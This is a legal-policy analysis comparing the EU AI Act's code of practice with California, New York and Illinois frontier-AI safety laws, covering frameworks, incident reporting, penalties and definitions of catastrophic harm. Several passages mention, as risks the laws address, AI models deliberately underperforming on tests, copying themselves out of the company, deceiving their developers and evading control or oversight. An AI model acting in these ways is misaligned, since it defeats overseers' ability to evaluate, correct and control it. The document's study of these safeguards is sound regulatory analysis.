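The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, divided into more specific "measures". Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The chapter defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means whatever developers of these models accept as best at the time. A framework that only matched those of a company's rivals could therefore fall short. This addresses a difficulty in SB 1047, because the AI Office could point to published research even if every developer's framework were equally lenient.

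The framework must describe the company's tests, its criteria for acceptable risk and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. These estimates can be ranges or probabilities, but the company must state its assumptions. A company that expects to reach a higher level in eight months would have trouble explaining why it had no safeguards ready.

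Under the chapter, each company also defines its own "trigger points" for running lighter tests during development, for example after a certain amount of training or before more staff get access. Compute is only one of the options. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) mistakenly describes trigger points as legal compute thresholds that bring additional obligations. This error illustrates the paper's own complaint that the rules it reviewed give too little operational guidance on risk assessment.

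The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and record any departures from it.

Companies can still rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic and others did with their voluntary ones. But they have to explain each change in a log, and the new version must still be state of the art.

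### Identifying and analyzing the risks

Commitment 2 requires a company to examine four risks for every model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The company must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

Under Commitment 3, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests.

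It is less strict about the estimates. A company can express a risk as a range of probabilities and euros, but it can also use a word such as "moderate". Alder's committee could report its risk as "low" without breaking this rule if it had reached that conclusion using state-of-the-art methods.

Companies must continue the analysis after release. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

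### Deciding whether to proceed

Commitment 4 requires the company to define risk tiers, which serve as capability thresholds. The company must base the tiers on the model's capabilities, make them "measurable", and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For risks other than the four that every company must examine, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Under the central test, in Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Because the test also covers development, a company cannot wait until a model is ready for sale to decide whether its risks are acceptable.

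The company decides whether the risk is acceptable using its own criteria, and the chapter never defines "acceptable". A cutoff of ten networks would be as measurable as Alder's cutoff of two.

Two further requirements make the lenient cutoff harder to defend. Alder would have to justify in its framework how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures in its safeguards. Its model's score jumped from one network to six on a second run, so Alder could hardly claim that the first score needed no margin. The AI Office would still need its own technical knowledge to judge whether the right cutoff was two, three or four.

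### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they must withstand attempts to get around them. The company must take into account how it releases the model. This matters most for open models, because the company cannot recall downloaded copies. The chapter suggests measures such as filtering training data, monitoring use and releasing the model in stages, but lets the company choose.

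The security requirements in Commitment 6 are closer to rules. The threats a company must protect its model against include a criminal group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the attack. They also include insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company. An appendix lists specific precautions, such as encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security and checking who has access to them at least every six months. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

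The chapter does not name foreign governments among the attackers. A company has to plan for them only if they count as "other expected threat actors", which they probably would for a leading developer. The security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models improve, the exemption will cover stronger models.

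### The model report and outside evaluators

Commitment 7 requires the company to give the AI Office a report on each model. In it, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that conclusion. The report must include the results of all relevant tests and, from each test, at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. These examples could show that a model failed a test because its software crashed. The company must also describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

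The company submits the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so this is not a licensing system. For its most capable models, a company must normally provide an update every six months.

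Companies must also have independent outsiders test the model before release, with two exceptions. A company may skip outside testing if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty. It may also skip this testing if the new model is about as safe as a suitable earlier model, or safer. A model released before the code was published can serve as the earlier model without having gone through the code's full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

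These evaluators examine the model, whereas the auditors in SB 1047 would have checked whether the developer complied with the law. The chapter requires companies to arrange outside assurance of their risk management only "as appropriate". A company could pass every independent evaluation without anyone outside checking whether it had kept the other promises in its framework.

### Interpreting Commitment 8

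The chapter is vaguest on how a company should organize itself. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign clear responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. The company must also give the people responsible "appropriate" resources and promote a "healthy risk culture".

The chapter presumes that a company meets the requirement to divide responsibilities if a board committee or independent body oversees risk, the executives in charge of research and products manage it, an executive who runs neither research nor products monitors it, and an internal auditor or similar person provides assurance. A company that chooses another structure has to show that it is suitable.

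In October 2026, the Commission published a report on how to interpret these duties, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report considers the ordinary meaning of the provision's words, the surrounding text and related law, the provision's purpose, proportionality, and *effet utile*, the principle that a law should be read so that it has practical effect. It also compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the analysis to set priorities for companies. It finds that the division of responsibilities most needs clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it.

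Suppose Alder's head of research also monitors its risks. On the ordinary meaning of the words, Alder may have done enough, because it has clearly given the job to someone. The surrounding text counts against Alder, because the safe harbor separates the two roles. The purpose also counts against it, because a head of research who wants to finish a model has a reason to play down its dangers. Proportionality might help if Alder is small, because the safe harbor requires smaller companies to have an executive monitor risk but does not repeat the ban on combining that job with research.

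Interpretation can thus turn a vague duty into questions that an official can answer from an organization chart. It helps much less with the "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk that the chapter also requires. The chapter suggests evidence such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, but a good result does not show that managers listen.

Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a Cambridge commentary on the Act, says that many of the Act's most consequential provisions on these models also "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

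Outsiders have also begun to assess companies against the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the code's measures on responsibility and on decisions to proceed. It includes Meta and three Chinese developers, none of which have signed the code.

### Reporting incidents and keeping records

Commitment 9 replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with deadlines for an initial report. The deadlines run from when the company learns its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

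| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

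These deadlines allow more time than the 72 hours in SB 1047 for most events, but less for an attack on a power grid. Companies may leave gaps in the initial report where they do not yet have information. They must update it at least every four weeks and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A near miss, in which serious harm could have occurred but did not, has no deadline of its own. The company may still have to update its model report or reconsider its framework in response.

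Under Commitment 10, companies keep detailed records for the AI Office. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may see much more than the public. Mistral, for example, could have given the AI Office an adequate framework even though METR found no published one.

### The Commission's powers and fines

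The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office. It can demand a developer's documents and evaluate the model, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making any of these requests.

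Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models more broadly, but oddly not with Article 55. To order changes on systemic risk, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first or use its power to restrict or recall it. The Commission can still fine a developer despite this gap.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million euros. Unlike California under SB 1047, the Commission can seek a penalty without waiting for harm or an imminent threat, but it must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

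The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93. It must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. When it sets the amount, it must consider any commitments the company made under the code, so signatories have some legal basis for expecting smaller fines. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation with more detailed procedures for fines and for bringing independent experts into evaluations.

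The chairs who drafted the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough people to use these powers well. They called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and for better pay and faster recruitment. They also complained that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. That would be a serious weakness, because the office's main legal test is whether companies are keeping up with the state of the art.

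### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the Framework Act, took effect in January 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* classifies the act and its enforcement decree as binding law that applies across the economy. The act requires "AI business operators", including companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, to assess and manage risks, whereas the EU places its systemic-risk duties on model providers.

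## 2025 to 2026: California, New York and Illinois bind companies to published frameworks

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of academic experts to advise California on regulating frontier AI. Their final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill, as the business news site PYMNTS noted, but strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Senator Wiener to try again. A month later, Wiener amended a pending bill, SB 53, to require companies to publish their safety frameworks. Newsom signed it on September 29 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

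SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough, while under SB 53 a court decides whether the developer published a plan on the required topics, followed it and told the truth about it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found the same shift from liability toward transparency in bills from New York and Michigan, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The new approach avoids the problem Anthropic raised in 2024, that officials might be wrong about which precautions work, but the state gives up most of its say over how much risk is acceptable.

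The idea of reasonable care remains only in the act's findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". No section of the act requires them to do so. Brookings, another think tank, therefore overstates the act's effect when it describes it as creating a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Brookings is more accurate when it says that much of the act codifies what major companies already claim to do.

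SB 53 leaves other law in place, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence. A published framework might help that person, because it shows which precautions the company thought necessary.

### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets separate tests for models and companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold but also set a minimum cost.

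Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework. The others must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights.

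A company that adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself used or intends to use. SB 1047 would have covered such a company if its own training was extensive and costly enough.

### What the framework must describe

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

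- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
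- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- organizing itself so that staff carry out the framework;
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The act leaves the content of the framework to the company. It does not limit how high a threshold can be or require a company to hold back a model that crosses one. A company could apparently satisfy the item on third parties by explaining that it seldom uses them.

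The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not clearly require the company to publish the change before relying on it. Suppose Alder's framework sets the cutoff at two practice networks, but its model takes over six. Alder could raise the cutoff to ten, release the model the next day and publish the new framework three weeks later.

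Alder would find it hard to do this quietly, because it must summarize its risk assessments and their results when it releases the model. But the state would have few grounds to object other than the timing.

### Reports at release and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

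A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

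Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as releasing it. Alder's plan to start with fifty vetted security firms and utilities would probably count as a release, because those organizations would use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

A company that uses a model only internally never has to publish a transparency report on it. Large frontier developers must therefore also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Developers only have to summarize the assessments they made, so a company with a framework that calls for few assessments may have little to send.

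### Incidents, false statements and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Individual reports are exempt from the public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals.

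The act also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban fills a gap that Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in 2024.

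Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. For one that takes in $20 billion, it is 0.005 percent, far below the maximum fines under EU law or SB 1047. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the total could be higher if a court treated each skipped test, for example, as a separate violation.

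SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction, but the act mentions no such power. A $1 million fine is unlikely to make a large developer delay a profitable model. The developer may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit, or about someone else using it as evidence in their own suit.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe their report is true.

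The legislature gave these employees an unusually strong position in court. An employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order temporary relief during the case and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each employee who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the complaints every quarter, except any that accuse them.

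The protection is weak in that it covers only employees with the listed responsibilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as covering contractors, but the act doesn't mention them. A software engineer without those responsibilities who found a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The protection is broader than the rest of the act in one respect, because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model the company makes, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

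### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act was much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. The text in AGORA's database entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Before releasing a model, they would have had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The act would also have barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

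The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum labels the ban on release "strict liability", which normally means liability without fault. The label is misleading because the ban applied only when the risk was unreasonable, so a court would have had to weigh much the same considerations as in a negligence case.

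Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it. The law firm Davis Polk describes passage of the amendments as a condition of her approval. New York governors often negotiate such "chapter amendments" when they sign a bill. Hochul said the duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

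The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the main text and replaced it with one modeled on SB 53. It removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the express power to seek injunctions and the duty to keep repeatable test records. It adopted California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The preamble also copies SB 53 and lists wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits to New Yorkers.

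The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, present the $3 million penalty as an increase in their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. It is higher than California's penalty. They also say that technology lobbyists and investors spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill.

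New York still requires more than California in several ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten matters. Developers have 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. A company also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

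The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write regulations and require additional reports, such as information gathered after an incident or a copy of each framework. In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, which the legislature has to adopt.

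To develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's major owners and its contacts for officials, and the company must renew it at least every two years. This requirement resembles a license, but the office does not have to judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

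Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. Hochul also said then that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office can make rules to carry out the act, but this power probably does not cover requiring a kill switch, because the act has no provision on shutting a model down.

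The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Companies have until January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. It adds that a new research center at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks, and that a state spokesperson would not detail how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

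A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither the law nor the state's announcement of the portal identifies the companies the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. The public should learn more once companies register, because the office must publish a list of those that have filed.

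### What Illinois adds

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 on May 29, 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which California had considered and dropped.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks from January 1, 2028. Audits begin the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.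 Lawmakers clarified the auditor qualifications and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The report must explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy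 of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An audit would probably reveal that Alder had skipped a second round of tests, but the auditor would not have to say whether a cutoff of ten networks was too high. Requiring an audit is still a considerable improvement on California's law, under which officials may learn of a skipped test only if an employee reports it or the company admits it.

The state's own access is less clear. Officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the company may redact it for the same reasons it may redact a published document. But the act also exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, which suggests lawmakers expected officials to hold some.

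Illinois combines California's internal reporting channel with New York's 72-hour deadline and registration, though companies must renew their registration every year. It also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. Its whistleblower protection resembles California's but lacks the burden of proof that favors employees and the award of legal fees, and the attorney general cannot seek a penalty for retaliation under the act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois act expressly rules out private lawsuits, while California's lets covered employees sue over retaliation. An Illinois employee would apparently have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

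Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. The drafting at least shows how closely the states followed one another. New York's penalty for failing to register refers to a "large frontier model", which its law never defines, and Illinois repeated the undefined term. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

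| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Report at release | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
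| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
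| Registration of large developers | No | At least every two years | At least yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, with a right to sue | No | Yes, with no new right to sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Who falls below the revenue line

In all three states, a small enough developer can avoid the heaviest duties even if its model is capable. Suppose a startup, Birch, raises $2 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $40 million in its first year. Birch must publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents. It does not need a framework, a summary of its risk assessments or an audit, even if its model is better at designing weapons than any of its rivals' models.

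Birch also faces no penalty for breaking the duties it does have, because in all three laws the section on the attorney general's penalties names only large frontier developers. If Birch hid an incident in which its model had killed someone, it would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under that section. Other laws might apply, depending on what Birch did.

The revenue threshold also lags behind a company's growth, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If Birch had $900 million in revenue in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer only in 2028, and it could release several models without a framework until then.

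Foreign companies have no special exemption. The definition does not limit revenue to sales in the state or the country, and it includes affiliates' revenue, so Alibaba could not avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work to a subsidiary with few sales. A standalone foreign laboratory with modest revenue would have the same light duties as Birch. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, released or operated at least partly in the state, but collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States would be difficult. If the company publishes its model's weights, Americans can keep using the model whatever happens to the company.

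A developer that trains its model efficiently enough may escape even the light duties. The Carnegie Endowment reports that critics say compute thresholds miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through better training methods. One such method is distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one. The original RAISE Act would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million. But the clause would have applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models overall, so it would mainly have covered smaller models from big companies. The final version omits the clause.

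These gaps raise the same "false security" objection that Newsom made to SB 1047. He nevertheless signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold for its most important duties. The EU has no revenue threshold for its systemic-risk duties, so Birch could have to produce a full risk assessment under EU law but little more than a fact sheet under California law.

There is still a good case for the line. The California Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A large developer can assign a team to write the framework, prepare quarterly summaries and work with auditors, whereas a startup might have to take people off safety research to do the same work. Training a frontier model has also been so expensive that few companies could do it without large revenue or a rich parent company. A company like Birch is possible, but a law written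 around it would burden other companies for the sake of a rare case.

Revenue is also easier to establish than danger. A company knows in January whether its revenue passed the threshold the year before, without running any tests. Outsiders can check the figure if the company publishes its accounts, though less easily if it is private. A threshold based on capabilities would follow the risk more closely, but the state would need reliable tests to decide which companies the law covered, and a company could dispute the results before doing anything the law required.

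These arguments justify exempting small developers from the framework and the audit, but they are much weaker as a justification for the lack of penalties. A small company can report a death and avoid lying about its model without a compliance department, and states could enforce those two duties against every frontier developer without changing the revenue threshold.

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law. It told the Department of Technology to review the bill's definitions every year, considering how early a company can tell whether they apply to it and whether outsiders can check that they do. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

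## How the laws define catastrophic harm

A large frontier developer must write a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and report "critical safety incidents", so the scope of both duties depends on how the law defines these terms. Small differences in wording between the American definitions determine whether an attack on a power grid counts.

### The definitions in order of date

SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, used the term "critical harm". It meant any of the following, if a covered model caused or "materially enabled" it:

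- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
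- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without any numbers. Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice is more concrete. It lists four risks that every developer must examine, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code's further examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

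The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 also used the term "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come from one of the four kinds of weapon, or from a model that did something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. *Guide to the RAISE Act* specifies that the crime had to be one in New York's penal code.

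SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

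- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one of the four kinds of weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word, as the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly show.

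| | SB 1047 | EU AI Act and code | Original RAISE Act | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Systemic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", undefined | No number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million in damage, except for weapons | No number | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
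| Single incident | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Pathways | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with limited supervision, comparable harms | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, others the developer identifies | Weapons, crimes with no meaningful human intervention | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks, four unsupervised crimes, evasion of control |
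| Causal test | Caused or materially enabled | Specific to the most advanced capabilities | Caused or materially enabled, with a stricter test if a person intervened | Materially contribute |
| Foreseeability | Not in the definition | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | Only if a person intervened | Foreseeable and material risk |
| Exclusions | Public information | None in the definition | None in the definition | Public information, lost share value, lawful federal activity |

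### How large the harm must be

SB 53 sets its casualty threshold at more than 50 people. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would qualify. Property damage is counted separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither threshold.

SB 1047 left "mass casualties" for a court to define. For weapons, it also set no dollar amount of damage that could qualify in place of casualties. If a radiological device contaminated a city center without killing anyone, the cleanup might cost billions, but the state would have had to rely on the clause about comparable harms.

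The kind of loss also matters. SB 1047 referred to "damage", whereas SB 53 requires "damage to, or loss of, property". Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business from closed shops and idle factories. If an attack destroyed $400 million worth of transformers and cost businesses $800 million in sales, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but a court applying SB 53 might count only the $400 million. SB 53 covers "intangible" property, so destroyed data could count, but future sales are harder to describe as property that a company already had.

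The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, at one point describes the bill as covering "rights in money or property", the phrase in New York's original act. Had the bill used that wording, California would have had a better argument for including lost income.

SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar threshold for inflation every year. The later state laws do not adjust their $1 billion threshold, so it will gradually become easier to meet. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion ten years from now would be worth about $744 million in today's money.

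### What counts as a single incident

None of the three state laws in force or due to take effect defines "incident". A pathogen released once would presumably be a single incident even if people kept dying for a year. A campaign of attacks is harder to classify. If a model acting alone used the same flaw to break into 300 hospitals over six weeks and did $4 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.2 billion. But a developer could argue that these were 300 incidents, each far below the damage threshold.

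SB 1047 avoided this problem for critical infrastructure by including a "series of cyberattacks". Under SB 53, the state would have to show that the attacks should be counted together, perhaps because one model carried them out with one method and for one purpose. Counting them together seems the better reading when a single instruction started the whole campaign, but it is less convincing if thousands of separate copies of a model each commit a small theft.

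The condition does keep the law from covering the ordinary losses from a widely used product. A model with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to $1 billion in scattered losses in a year without causing anything like a catastrophe.

### Weapons and expert-level assistance

The weapons pathway applies even if a person supervises the model and makes every decision, as long as the model gives "expert-level assistance". The three laws do not define that phrase either. Working out why a synthesis had failed would probably qualify, but helping a chemist convert units would not, even if it saved time.

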